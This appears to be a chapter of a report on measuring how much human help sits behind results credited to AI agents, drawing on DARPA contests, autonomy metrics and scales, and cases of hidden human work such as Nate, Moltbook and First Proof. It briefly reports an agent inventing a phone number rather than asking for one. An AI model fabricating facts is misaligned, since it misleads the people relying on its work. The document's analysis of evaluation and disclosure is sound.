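DARPA took many precautions to make sure the supervisor worked alone. It watched the staging area with staff and cameras and recorded the base station's screen. It kept team members who were waiting for their run isolated and without phones, and monitored the radio spectrum for forbidden signals. Nobody at the entrance could use the internet or make a call during a run. However, the supervisor and the pit crew could talk freely, so the crew could still offer opinions even though they could not look at the map.

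### Timing the controls: the Triage Challenge

In the Triage Challenge, whose final DARPA scheduled for November 2026, drones and ground robots must find and assess disaster casualties, played by actors and dummies. DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) again allow each team five people. The main change from 2021 is that DARPA now separates the human help it cares about from other help.

Finding people, judging their injuries and ranking their urgency must be fully autonomous. An operator may not submit reports by hand, mark a region of interest, take a photo, or even confirm or reject a category that the system proposes. In 2021 the supervisor was allowed to do all of this.

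Teams may move the robot by remote control, but a clock runs whenever someone picks up a control stick or steps into a marked zone around the base station, and each instance adds at least 15 seconds. To reach the last stage, in which robots work alongside human medics, a team has to run autonomously for at least 80 per cent of each run on the first three courses. In a 30-minute run, that leaves six minutes of human control, or at most 24 interventions of the minimum length. In the last stage, each autonomous minute earns bonus points, though the June 2026 version of the rules did not yet specify how many.

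On some courses, a team without a suitable robot may have a person carry the sensors past the casualties. DARPA allows this because it wants to test the medical assessment, and the person carrying the sensors contributes nothing to that. Permitting human labour here while banning human decisions is a practical answer to the problem that HustleGPT raised.

The 2026 rules also limit the free conversation allowed in 2021. On the courses that test single skills, operators sit in a tent away from the launch area and talk to colleagues over radios that DARPA provides. A team that uses the radios to describe the course or a casualty forfeits the run. Extra computers may process data but must have no controls that a person could reach.

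The clock seems risky because the rules contain no exemption for safety interventions. Teams are expected to take over when a drone behaves erratically, but a team close to its 20 per cent limit would have a reason to wait a few seconds in the hope that the drone recovers. DARPA can stop ground robots itself, which reduces the danger, but an organiser who counts help against a team should exempt safety interventions.

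### Bans on sealed machines

The Subterranean Challenge also had a simulated contest, in which DARPA banned all human help during runs. Teams uploaded their software, and DARPA ran it in the cloud on courses they had never seen. It did not score entries that needed further human input. Simulated runs were easy to repeat, so DARPA ran each entry several times on each of several courses and averaged the results, whereas a single run decided the physical final.

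DARPA's two cybersecurity contests worked in a similar way. At the Cyber Grand Challenge final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, seven programs defended copies of the same software against each other. Each had to find flaws, repair its own copy and prove that its rivals' copies were still vulnerable. The programs ran on computers that DARPA supplied and disconnected from the internet, while their makers sat in the audience.

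For each piece of software in each round, a program's score was the product of three numbers:

score = availability × security × evaluation

DARPA scored each competing program by multiplying three numbers, for availability, security and evaluation. Availability ran from 0 to 100 and measured whether the repaired software still worked and how fast it ran. Security was 2 if no rival had proved a flaw in that software and 1 otherwise. Evaluation rose from 1 to 2 with the share of rivals whose copies the program had proved vulnerable. A repair that broke the software therefore earned no points, however secure it was.

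The winner, a program called Mayhem, stopped working properly partway through the final. The Robotics Challenge would have let its makers reset it at the loss of ten minutes, but the cybersecurity contest didn't let them intervene, and Mayhem won on the lead it had already built. The result therefore included Mayhem's failure to recover by itself, which a quick restart would have hidden.

The AI Cyber Challenge, which finished in August 2025, added language models. Seven finalists' systems searched for flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used open-source software, and wrote repairs. The systems ran in cloud accounts provided by the organisers, with fixed budgets, and nobody could intervene once a scored round had begun. A proven flaw was worth up to two points and a working repair up to six. Both earned fewer points the longer the system took, and a high share of wrong submissions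 reduced the total.

Together, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied repairs for 11. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. No comparable figure exists for the 2015 robots because nobody priced their operators' time. When an entry runs on the organiser's accounts and no person can help, the computing bill is nearly the full cost of the run.

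The limit on human help applied only during the run. The finalists' engineers had spent about two years building their systems, and they decided how the systems would divide up the work and check their own repairs. But they did this without knowing which flaws the systems would face, just as Stanford's team had tuned Stanley before knowing the route. These are the cleanest results from any DARPA contest on what systems can do without human help during a run.

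### Which method suits a business agent

Most of these methods are much less effective when an agent runs a business through email, bank accounts and websites, often for weeks.

Slowing the connection would be nearly useless in a business challenge, because a person can give business advice in a sentence, while steering a robot arm requires a steady stream of pictures. At the 9,600 bits per second that DARPA allowed in 2015, a 500-word plan would reach the agent in about two and a half seconds. The organiser could instead deliver messages only once a day. That would stop a person from answering customers in the agent's name, but it would hardly affect choices about what to sell and at what price, because those can wait a day.

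A cap on helpers has a similar weakness. One supervisor is a tight limit when several robots need attention within an hour, but over three months one person working office hours would put in about 500 hours, enough to run a small shop personally. The cap would work better if each supervisor had to oversee, for example, fifty agents in fifty separate businesses. DARPA could also enforce its limit because everyone was in one place for an hour, whereas no organiser can take away an operator's phone for three months or check who else is in the room.

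Penalising help suits a long business run better, because some help is unavoidable and a penalty doesn't end the run. However, the size of the penalty is hard to set. DARPA's penalties were in minutes, which don't reflect how much a business decision matters. Under the Triage Challenge's clock, telling an agent to "sell phone cases instead" would carry a 15-second penalty, the same as clicking to dismiss a pop-up. Penalties also work only for help that the organiser knows about, and they give the operator a reason to hide help.

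Of the four options, only a ban on human help would justify the claim that an agent did the work alone. The organiser can enforce a ban on a sealed computer by controlling everything that enters it. A business agent can't be sealed in this way because it has to read websites and messages from strangers. A friend of the operator could message it with pricing advice, or the operator could publish advice on a website. Some steps, such as identity checks at a bank, also require a human.

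The organiser can still prevent some human help by running the agent on the organiser's own machines, as in the AI Cyber Challenge, and holding the passwords to the email, bank and shop accounts. The operator would hand over the scaffold before the start and could not change it or log in afterwards. This would prevent the easiest kinds of help. The operator could then help only through the outside world, and any message sent to the agent would at least leave a copy in its inbox.

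For acts that the law or a bank requires of a person, the best model is the Triage Challenge, which sorts help by kind. People can freely show a passport or type in a security code, which is like carrying the sensors. The operator should not choose the product, set the price, or approve or reject the agent's proposals, because these are like judging the casualty. The organiser's own staff should do the permitted acts, as DARPA kept control of the emergency stop in the desert, because an operator reading out a security code can easily add advice.

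Some acts will not fit either list. If a supplier insists on a phone call with a human, the person who makes the call will probably have to negotiate. The organiser could have its staff read from a script that the agent writes, or refuse the call and let the agent find another supplier. Refusing is stricter, but a capable agent may then fail because it lacks a human voice, much as one can fail a benchmark because of a CAPTCHA. For a challenge meant to give early warning, the script is probably better, as long as the organiser publishes the call.

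## Measuring how much of the work the humans did

Even under a strict list of permitted help, people do some of the work behind every result, and an organiser who compares two entries needs to know how much. The organiser can't rely on the word "autonomous", because a company can apply it both to an agent that ran untouched for a month and to one whose questions its staff answered every hour. The developer can't supply a figure in advance either. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of millions of interactions with the company's models, concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine how independently an agent works. Its coding agent, Claude Code, asks for approval of every action unless the user switches this off, so the same model can look more or less independent depending on a setting. A figure for autonomy therefore describes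 one run with particular people, and somebody has to collect it during that run.

### Kinds of human contribution

Human contributions differ in when people make them and in how much they decide.

| Kind | Example from an online shop | What to record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building the scaffold | Writing the software that lets the model send email and keep notes | Hours, and the code as it stood at the start |
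| Writing the instructions | "Sell phone cases to students" | The full text |
| Physical work on the agent's orders | Photographing a sample, posting parcels | Minutes, and the agent's order |
| Legal signatures | Signing a supply contract | Minutes, and anything the signer changed |
| Advice | Telling the agent that its price looks high | The exact words |
| Decisions | Choosing one of three suppliers | The options and the choice |
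| Rescues | Cancelling a mistaken bulk order | What went wrong and who noticed |

The organiser needs to know what the humans advised and decided, because how long advice or a decision takes is a poor guide to how much it matters, as with the Triage Challenge's clock.

Physical work is neutral only if the person adds no judgement to it. If the agent asks for a good photo of a mug, and the helper arranges the lighting and discards forty bad shots, the helper has supplied taste as well as labour. Rescues are easy to undercount because they also involve judgement. Cancelling an order takes one click, but somebody first had to notice that the agent had ordered 500 mugs instead of 50, and noticing such mistakes is a large part of a manager's job.

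Who starts the exchange also matters. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that work with people, sorts human input into clarification (supplying a missing fact), feedback (correcting a draft or plan) and control (approving, vetoing or taking over an action). Either side can initiate each kind. In one task, a customer wants the cheapest flights a day later. An agent working alone kept the customer's business-class cabin and failed. With a human partner, it asked which cabin to book, was told "economy" and passed. The human supplied the fact, but the agent had recognised that it was missing. If the human had instead had to notice the wrong cabin and object, the same answer would have counted as rescuing the agent.

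Anthropic's data suggest which kinds of human help are common in practice. When Claude Code stopped on its own, it did so in 35 per cent of cases to offer the user a choice between approaches, and in 12 per cent to ask for passwords or other access. When users interrupted it, they were supplying missing technical context or corrections 32 per cent of the time. The data come from coding sessions, and Claude itself classified the reasons. Still, Claude Code handed over a decision almost three times as often as it asked for access, and access is the kind of help an organiser could readily allow.

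*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) has a language model rate an agent's independence from 1 to 5. Only unnecessary steering by the user lowers the rating, so an agent can ask essential questions about facts it could not have known. This sensible rule would have suited the App Store experiment, where the agent invented a phone number, perhaps to avoid asking for one. It is harder to apply to a business, because a request for a fact can look much like a request for a decision. An agent buying someone a coat can fairly ask which colour they would like, but an agent running a coat shop should work out the colours for itself.

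### Workers whom the agent hires

An agent with a budget can also hire people. Suppose it advertises on a freelance site for a logo, picks one of twelve applicants, writes the brief, pays $40 and asks for changes to the first draft. The agent should still get credit for the overall result, just as a café owner who hires a decorator gets credit for opening the café. The organiser should treat the logo as something the agent bought, like web hosting, and deduct its price when calculating profit.

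Work done by people the agent hires can be left out of the count of human help only if the agent found the worker itself, paid the going rate from its own budget and hired somebody with no tie to the operator. A designer who normally charges $400 but accepts $40 because the operator is a friend has given the business $360 worth of work. If the operator arranged the discount without disclosing it, that is undeclared human work, and it is hard to detect.

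The organiser should also publish what the agent hired people to do. An agent could pay a manager $500 a month to choose the products, set the prices and answer the customers. The profit would then be evidence that the agent can pick a manager, rather than that it can run a shop.

### Counting interventions and minutes

Let *T* be the length of a run in hours, *N* the number of interventions, *m* the minutes people spent on them and *Y* the outcome, such as the number of orders delivered. Then:

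interventions per hour = *N* / *T*

mean time between interventions = *T* / *N*

human minutes per unit of outcome = *m* / *Y*

For example, an agent might run a shop for 200 hours and deliver 60 orders, with 8 human interventions that take 120 minutes in all. That works out to 0.04 interventions per hour, or one every 25 hours on average, and 2 minutes of human work per order.

The number of interventions per hour and the average time between interventions measure the same thing, and both depend on whether waiting time is counted. The App Store agent had five interventions, which is one every nine minutes over its 45 minutes of work, but one every two days over the ten days until Apple published the app. Business agents spend a lot of time waiting for suppliers and customers, so an operator who wants an agent to look more autonomous will count calendar time instead of working time.

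Waiting doesn't improve the figure for minutes per unit of outcome, because an idle agent delivers no orders. But if *Y* is profit, the measure makes no sense for a business that loses money, so orders or revenue are a better choice. It also leaves out the preparation. Kapoor and colleagues' eight hours of setup come to 480 minutes for a single app. If an operator uses the same setup, which took *s* minutes, for *K* runs, a fairer version is:

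human minutes per unit of outcome = (*s* / *K* + *m*) / *Y*

A scaffold that thousands of people use for many kinds of work adds almost nothing to the human effort counted for any one run, while the effort of building a scaffold for a single challenge counts in full.

Another approach measures how often an agent succeeds within a set number of interventions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) defines TCR@*k* as the share of tasks an agent completes with at most *k* interventions each, where an intervention is a person's approval of an action that might breach a security policy. TCR@0 counts only tasks completed without help, while TCR@∞ sets no limit on help and so measures capability alone. Suppose 100 copies of an agent each try to open a shop and take a first order, and 10 succeed alone, 45 with at most two interventions, and 60 with no limit. TCR@0 is then 0.10,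 TCR@2 is 0.45 and TCR@∞ is 0.60, so half of the attempts succeeded only because people helped. Even an all-knowing agent usually couldn't reach a perfect TCR@0, because some tasks can't be finished without human approval. A bank's identity check would likewise prevent an agent from opening a shop without help.

*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), which deals with agents for scientific research, divides by decisions instead of hours:

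human-intervention rate = mandatory human gates / consequential decisions

A gate is a point where the agent has to wait for a person. If a run involves 40 consequential decisions and a person must approve 10 of them, the gate rate is 0.25. Idle time can't lower this rate, but an operator could by counting many trivial choices as consequential.

### California's disengagement reports

Self-driving car tests provide a long public record of firms counting their own interventions. From 2014, California required companies testing these cars on public roads to report each year how often they had disengaged the self-driving mode. They had to count disengagements when the technology detected a failure or when the test driver had to take over immediately for safety. Journalists used the reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement.

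The companies decided whether safety had required a takeover. Apple's report for 2018 showed about one disengagement every 1.1 miles. But Apple also told the state that since July it had been tracking "important" disengagements, those that might have led to an accident or a traffic violation. These happened about once every 2,000 miles. The cars may have improved during the year, but a more than thousandfold improvement is very unlikely, so most of the difference must come from the definition.

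The reports for 2019 put the Chinese company Baidu at the top, with 6 disengagements in about 108,300 miles, or one every 18,050 miles. Waymo, Google's sister company, had 110 in 1.45 million miles, or one about every 13,200 miles. A year earlier, Baidu had averaged one about every 206 miles. Readers could not tell whether Baidu's cars had become almost ninety times better, had moved to easier roads or had drivers who applied a different standard. Baidu's total was also so small that three more disengagements would have put it behind Waymo.

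An organiser can avoid many disputes about how much of the work the humans did by recording every human act, with its time and content, and having someone other than the operator classify the acts afterwards. Some disputes will remain, such as whether a crashed scaffold is the agent's fault, but a reader who disagrees with a classification can redo the count from the record.

### How long an agent can go unattended

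Even an accurate count of interventions measures the help people gave, which may differ from the help the agent needed. A nervous operator may interrupt an agent that is working well ten times a day, while a careless one may ignore a failing agent and report that there were no interventions.

Robotics researchers have a measure that gets round this. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), described neglect tolerance, which is how well a robot's performance holds up as time passes since a person last attended to it. To measure it, an experimenter leaves the robot alone and notes how long its performance stays above an acceptable level. This is the neglect time. Together with the interaction time, the time a person needs to bring the robot back up to standard, it gives the share of a person's attention that the robot takes:

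attention demand = interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time)

If one hour of attention keeps a shop running acceptably for the next nine hours, the attention demand is 0.1, and one person could in principle look after ten such shops. A person looking after fifty could spend only a little over a minute per hour on each.

In a business trial, the organiser could cut off all human help in randomly chosen weeks and compare orders, complaints and cash with those in the other weeks. The main difficulty is that businesses decline slowly. An agent that forgets to pay its supplier can keep selling from stock for a month, so the mistake would not show up in a one-week test.

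Anthropic's figures come from ordinary use, where nobody withholds help on purpose. The company measured how long Claude Code worked at a stretch before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one stretch in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The length of a stretch is only a rough substitute for neglect time, because a stretch also ends when the job is done. A faster model can therefore look less autonomous.

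Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The drop in interventions would be much less convincing without the higher success rate, because it could mean that people had stopped checking.

Claude Code appears more autonomous with experienced users than with new ones if we count approvals, but less autonomous if we count interruptions. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and very experienced users did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They had stopped approving each step and were watching instead.

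Anthropic could see far less of the agents that other companies build on its models. It could examine only individual actions, and it warns that a person may later review the output of an agent that appears to work alone. The model supplier's records therefore can't show on their own that nobody helped.

### Scales of autonomy

Scales sort systems into levels instead of giving a rate. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who drew up ten levels in 1978 for remote-controlled undersea vehicles. At level 1, the computer gives no help. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a few at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects within a set time. From level 7 it acts without asking. It always tells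 the person afterwards at level 7, but only on request at level 8 and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person.

If the supervisor falls asleep, a shop at level 6 keeps buying stock, whereas a shop at level 5 stops.

One level of automation rarely fits a whole business. An agent may set prices without telling anyone while a person handles everything to do with the bank. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed rating four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. With separate ratings, an organiser could rate an agent high on researching products and low on choosing one.

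These scales also leave out how hard the job is. ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems), a framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed with other agencies from 2003, rates the complexity of a system's mission and the difficulty of its environment as well as its independence from people. An agent that sells snacks to friendly colleagues without any help could rate below one that imports goods, sells them to strangers and needs help once a week. A bare count of interventions would rank the snack seller higher. However, somebody has to score the difficulty, which has no natural unit.

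Recent scales for AI agents mostly describe roles. Feng and colleagues place three users with more hands-on roles below the approver and the observer. The "operator" (not the operator who enters an agent in a challenge) plans the work and calls on the agent when needed. The "collaborator" shares the work with the agent and can take over any part of it. The "consultant" provides expertise and preferences at the agent's request, but may have no way to take over.

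Different scales use the same words and numbers for different things. Lassiter and Bent compare Feng and colleagues' scale with one that describes the AI's role, where a level-2 AI is a "consultant" that gives substantial help but only when a human asks. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the human is the consultant at level 3 and the agent leads. The scale Wu and colleagues use runs in the opposite direction, from A1, where the agent works alone, to A5, where a human drives the work and the agent assists, so an agent at "level 5" could be fully independent or hardly independent at all.

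Other proposals go into more detail about who controls what. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) bases its five levels on who starts a task, who splits it into parts, who carries it out and who may change the way people and AI work together. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), written for supply chains, measures how much initiative an agent takes and how far it controls decisions, and combines the two into one score. A single score is convenient for ranking, but it can hide differences between agents. Under a simple average, an agent that takes all the initiative but controls no decisions would tie with one that does the reverse. For an outcome challenge, it would be better to publish the separate ratings.

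### What the scaffold adds

A count of interventions leaves out the scaffold. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by ARC Prize, shows how much difference the scaffold can make. Agents play unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and are scored on how few actions they need compared with human players.

In November 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. That run used a scaffold (the software around the model) adapted for OpenAI's models. Using the standard scaffold instead lowered the score by almost 30 points, to 70.3 per cent, an ARC Prize figure cited in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

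ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about the preceding model, explains the difference between the standard and adapted scaffolds. On the standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. With the adapted scaffold, GPT-6 Astra's best score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent, and the cost fell from about $26,000 to $19,000. The gap was far wider when ARC Prize set the model to reason only a little, with scores of 17.5 per cent on the standard scaffold and 98.0 per cent on the adapted one.

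OpenAI had found the same thing with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

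The gap is not all human work. People wrote both scaffolds, but the two settings contain no hints about any game, and OpenAI already used them in its products. Using them is more like letting someone keep their notebook than telling them the answer. ARC Prize now publishes both results, because one shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions and the other shows how a model performs with the features its developer designed for it. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, told The Decoder that different settings for different companies are acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported."

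A scaffold for running a business is seldom this neutral. It may contain business decisions, such as a list of suppliers, a pricing formula or a check that blocks sales below cost. Even on ordinary benchmarks, the reported scores for one model vary widely. Marie (2026) points out in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that Anthropic reported 26.9 per cent for its Claude Opus 5 on the AutomationBench test, while Meta reported 50.3 per cent for the same model. An organiser who wants to attribute results to the model should run every model in one plain scaffold as well as in the operators' own.

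### The agent alone, the humans alone and both together

Counts, minutes and levels describe what people did, but they don't measure how much it was worth. A ten-minute penalty for a reset doesn't either, because the organiser picks the number. To find out what the human work was worth, the organiser has to run the business without the humans and, separately, without the agent.

Take three shops, with invented figures, that start with the same money and run for the same time.

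| Who runs the shop | Profit |
| --- | --- |
| Agent alone | $300 |
| Humans alone | $3,200 |
| Both together | $4,000 |

The humans earned $3,200 without the agent and $4,000 with it, so by that measure the agent contributed $800. But the agent earned only $300 by itself. Its contribution to the $4,000 is therefore between $300 and $800, and the humans' is between $3,200 and $3,700.

The range exists because the two earn $500 more together than separately ($4,000 − $300 − $3,200). Perhaps the agent answers customers at night and the humans choose better stock. Neither would have earned that $500 without the other, so we can't credit it to either one from these figures. Game theorists often split such gains with the Shapley value, which here gives the agent $550, the average of the two ends of the range. That is a reasonable way to divide money, but a test's result should be the range.

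All three arms are necessary. Without the humans-alone arm, the organiser would know that the profit rose from $300 to $4,000 when people joined in, but not whether the agent helped them. If the humans could have earned $4,500 by themselves, the agent cost them $500. Without the agent-alone arm, the organiser would know that the agent is worth $800 to this team, which an employer might care about, but not whether it can earn anything unaided. Without the joint arm, nobody could interpret the $4,000, which is the result a company is most likely to announce.

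Wu and colleagues' experiments include two of these arms. When agents worked with a human as an equal partner, they completed up to 65.4 per cent of the tasks they had failed alone, which is good evidence that the humans helped them. But the agent is still available at the most human-driven level of the scale, so no level tests the human alone, and the gain doesn't measure how much the agents helped the humans. Wu and colleagues also found that giving the human more authority sometimes made results worse, so a joint arm won't always perform best.

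The humans-alone arm is the hardest to design. It needs people with the same skills as those in the joint arm, but not the same people, because they would already know what sells. The hours people work also affect the result. Suppose they worked 100 hours alone but 10 with the agent, and the organiser deducts $20 an hour for their time. The humans-alone profit falls to $1,200 and the joint profit to $3,800, so the top of the agent's range rises from $800 to $2,600. Most of the agent's value would then come from saving people 90 hours of work, which the original figures left out. The organiser should publish the result with and without wages, and subtract the agent's computing bill from both.

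Each arm also needs repeated runs. If the standard deviation of profits across shops is about $1,000, then even with 50 shops in each arm, the $800 estimate would have a standard error of $200. With one shop in each arm, the standard error would be about $1,400, and the agent could easily appear to have made things worse.

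## Detecting human work that is not declared

All of these measures work only if the organiser knows who helped. If an operator secretly has a friend answer the agent's customers, the intervention count stays at zero and the "agent alone" result includes the friend's work. This is undeclared human work, meaning human labour or decisions that contribute to a result presented as the agent's own.

### The chess Turk and the shopping app

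People passed off human work as a machine's long before computers. In 1770, the engineer Wolfgang von Kempelen showed the Austrian court a life-size figure in Turkish dress that seemed to play chess by clockwork. Before a game, he opened the doors of the cabinet beneath it to show the audience the machinery. A strong chess player hidden inside slid out of sight as the doors opened, then worked the figure's arm during the game. The figure, known as the Turk, toured Europe and America for decades.

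In an 1836 essay, Edgar Allan Poe made one of the better arguments that a person was hidden inside the chess-playing machine then owned by Johann Maelzel. Maelzel travelled with an assistant called Schlumberger, whom nobody ever saw during a game. When Schlumberger fell ill in Richmond, Virginia, the chess performances stopped. Poe got some of the machine's mechanics wrong, but this argument did not depend on them.

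The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleges in a *Complaint* (2025) that Nate, a shopping app founded in 2018, also relied on hidden people. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI completed users' purchases across online shops, and the company raised over $42 million. In February 2020, an investor asked how often a human had to get involved, and Saniger replied that the automation succeeded 93 to 97 per cent of the time. According to the SEC, workers, many of them contractors in the Philippines, were then completing virtually all orders by hand. In June 2021, an employee confirmed to Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

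The investor had also tried the app, and the purchase appeared to work. This was weak evidence, because Saniger allegedly kept engineers on standby during demonstrations. He also gave them a "VIP" list of investors' email addresses, so that workers would complete those people's later orders promptly. An order from an address that Nate could not link to an investor would have been a much better test. Saniger had told another investor that an average order took 10 seconds, which is too fast for a person to type an address and a card number, so timing a few anonymous orders might have been enough to detect the human work.

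Nate's records would have shown whether people were doing the work. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2025) describes a dashboard that displayed the automation rate. Saniger allegedly restricted access to it and told people the figures were a trade secret. Nate also used hundreds of contractors, whose pay should have appeared in its accounts.

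In June 2022, the news site The Information cast doubt on Nate's use of AI. The company failed to raise more money and closed in January 2023. Prosecutors charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud in April 2025. He pleaded not guilty. In June 2026, *The First Real Test*, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, described the case as still at an early stage.

### People behind the agents on Moltbook

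Moltbook, a social network that opened in late January 2026, was supposed to let only AI agents post. Within days, agents appeared to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, claimed to be conscious and written manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) gathers evidence that people were behind much of this activity. The security firm Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database open to anyone, and that about 17,000 human accounts ran its 1.5 million agents. The news site 404 Media found that people could use the same flaw to post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site.

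These findings show that people could have written the posts, but not which ones they wrote. Li tried to work that out from timing. Moltbook's agents ran on OpenClaw, the scaffold from the App Store experiment, which wakes an agent at set intervals, typically every four hours or more, to look at the site and perhaps post. An agent left alone should therefore post fairly regularly, while a person who tells it to post something now breaks the pattern. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

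CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

An agent that waits 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours between posts has a CoV of about 0.2. One that waits 30 minutes, 30 minutes, an hour and 14 hours has the same average gap but a CoV of about 1.4. Li classified accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15 per cent were autonomous by this measure, 55 per cent were human-influenced and 30 per cent were unclear.

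Li also looked for the first account to post on each of six viral themes, and none of these accounts was clearly autonomous. The consciousness claims, Crustafarianism and the promotion of cryptocurrency all began with irregular accounts. Agents' habit of writing about "my human" came from Moltbook's instruction file, which suggested sharing something they had helped their human with.

The percentages are less reliable than they look. Li had no posts of known authorship to test the method on. The main check relied on an outage, after which people had to reconnect their agents. Li reports that irregular accounts came back first and takes this as confirmation, but elsewhere in the paper Li writes that regular accounts came back first.

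Timing also can't separate a machine's decisions from a person's. Someone can write a week of posts and schedule one every four hours, and the account will look autonomous. Li's data include four accounts that together wrote nearly a third of the comments in the initial period, often within seconds of each other. Li takes this rapid, regular commenting as evidence that a human was running scripts, but elsewhere in the study counts regular posting as a sign of autonomy. It is safer to conclude that Moltbook's viral posts are poor evidence of what agents do on their own, because people could have written or prompted any of them.

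An owner can also supply the ideas before the challenge starts, like an operator who writes a business plan into an agent's instructions. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners write the files that set a Moltbook agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An owner could write "you have founded a religion" and leave the agent alone for a month. The agent would post at regular intervals, but the religion would still be the owner's idea.

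### What entrants disclosed in First Proof

Entrants can honestly describe the help they gave an AI and still leave out details a reader needs to judge it. This happened in First Proof, a challenge testing whether AI could solve research-level mathematics problems "without an expert in the loop". In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posted ten problems that they had solved but not published (*First Proof*, 2026). They also posted encrypted answers and gave everyone about a week to work on the problems.

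Entrants ran their own systems. The organisers' website said the AI should not rely on people for "any mathematical idea or content", and their paper asked for complete transcripts, but the organisers did not enforce any rules. Three entrants gave quite different accounts of what people had done: OpenAI in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), a Google DeepMind team in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026), and a small entrant on the code-sharing site GitHub in *First Proof* (Butlerj9, 2026).

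| Entrant | Human prompting | Human selection | Checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful | Picked the best of a few attempts on some problems | Experts gave feedback, and staff then asked the model to expand or clarify some proofs |
| Google DeepMind | Pasted in the problems and a checking prompt written beforehand | Chose between the answers of two agents | Experts rated the final answers without changing them |
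| Butlerj9 | Sent prompts and passed work between models | Made administrative decisions under rules set beforehand | A second AI model reviewed the work |

OpenAI described its approach as "limited human supervision" and acknowledged that the process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation. Telling a model to retry a strategy shows it which of its ideas looked promising, which could be a large part of the work on a research problem, even though the instruction adds no new mathematics. OpenAI also published prompts that "aim to simulate" its manual exchanges with the model, but readers cannot use a simulation to count the actual interventions.

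The DeepMind team raised its score by choosing between answers from two versions of its agent, Aletheia. One version solved four of the ten problems, and the other solved five, counting a proof on which the experts disagreed. The chosen answers solved six, so choosing between two attempts added one or two problems, and choosing among fifty could have added more. The team admitted that it drew on its own expertise to choose.

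They also discussed the case where a reviewer asks the AI to clarify a step and gets a more rigorous answer. They thought the result might still count as autonomous if the transcript were public and the reviewer's question contained no mathematical ideas. But they pointed out that it takes an expert to know which step to ask about.

Scientific American reported in *AI just got its toughest math test yet* that several other submissions seemed to come from week-long dialogues between people and AI. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, asked, "how do we judge how much is human and how much is AI?" The organisers had no way to answer this for February's entries. In *First Proof Second Batch*, their report on the second round, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) listed the autonomy of the first round's systems as "Not verified". They rated it "Near-guaranteed" for the second round, in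 which they ran every system themselves.

### Taking the run out of the operator's hands

For the second round, teams handed over their code. The organisers ran each system on a fresh cloud computer, gave it the ten problems and let it work for up to 24 hours with no further input. They then saved the logs and shut the computer down. DARPA had also run the entries itself in its cybersecurity contests.

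When the organiser runs the agent, the operator can't control it directly, and an entrant can't submit the best of fifty attempts. The organiser can still miss human work that went into the scaffold beforehand, and people who help the agent over the internet. For example, a scaffold could include a tool called "market research" that sends the agent's questions to an office where the operator's staff write the answers. From the organiser's computer, this would look like any other online service.

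First Proof mostly closed that gap by requiring open code that called only publicly available models. A small gap remained because entrants supplied any access keys their systems needed. A model's developer could in principle have used these keys to recognise the calls, much as Nate allegedly recognised its investors' orders. There is no sign that anyone did this, and an organiser can rule it out by buying its own keys.

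In mathematics, the computing costs little. In the third round, in October 2026, the best system solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888, while OpenAI's solved seven for $36, according to First Proof (2026). The rules also excluded some entrants. Wang Fang (2026), in *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉*, reported that the requirement for public models had kept Aletheia out of the second round. In a business trial, the organiser might also have to hold the accounts of every entrant's shop for months and handle the contracts, refunds and taxes.

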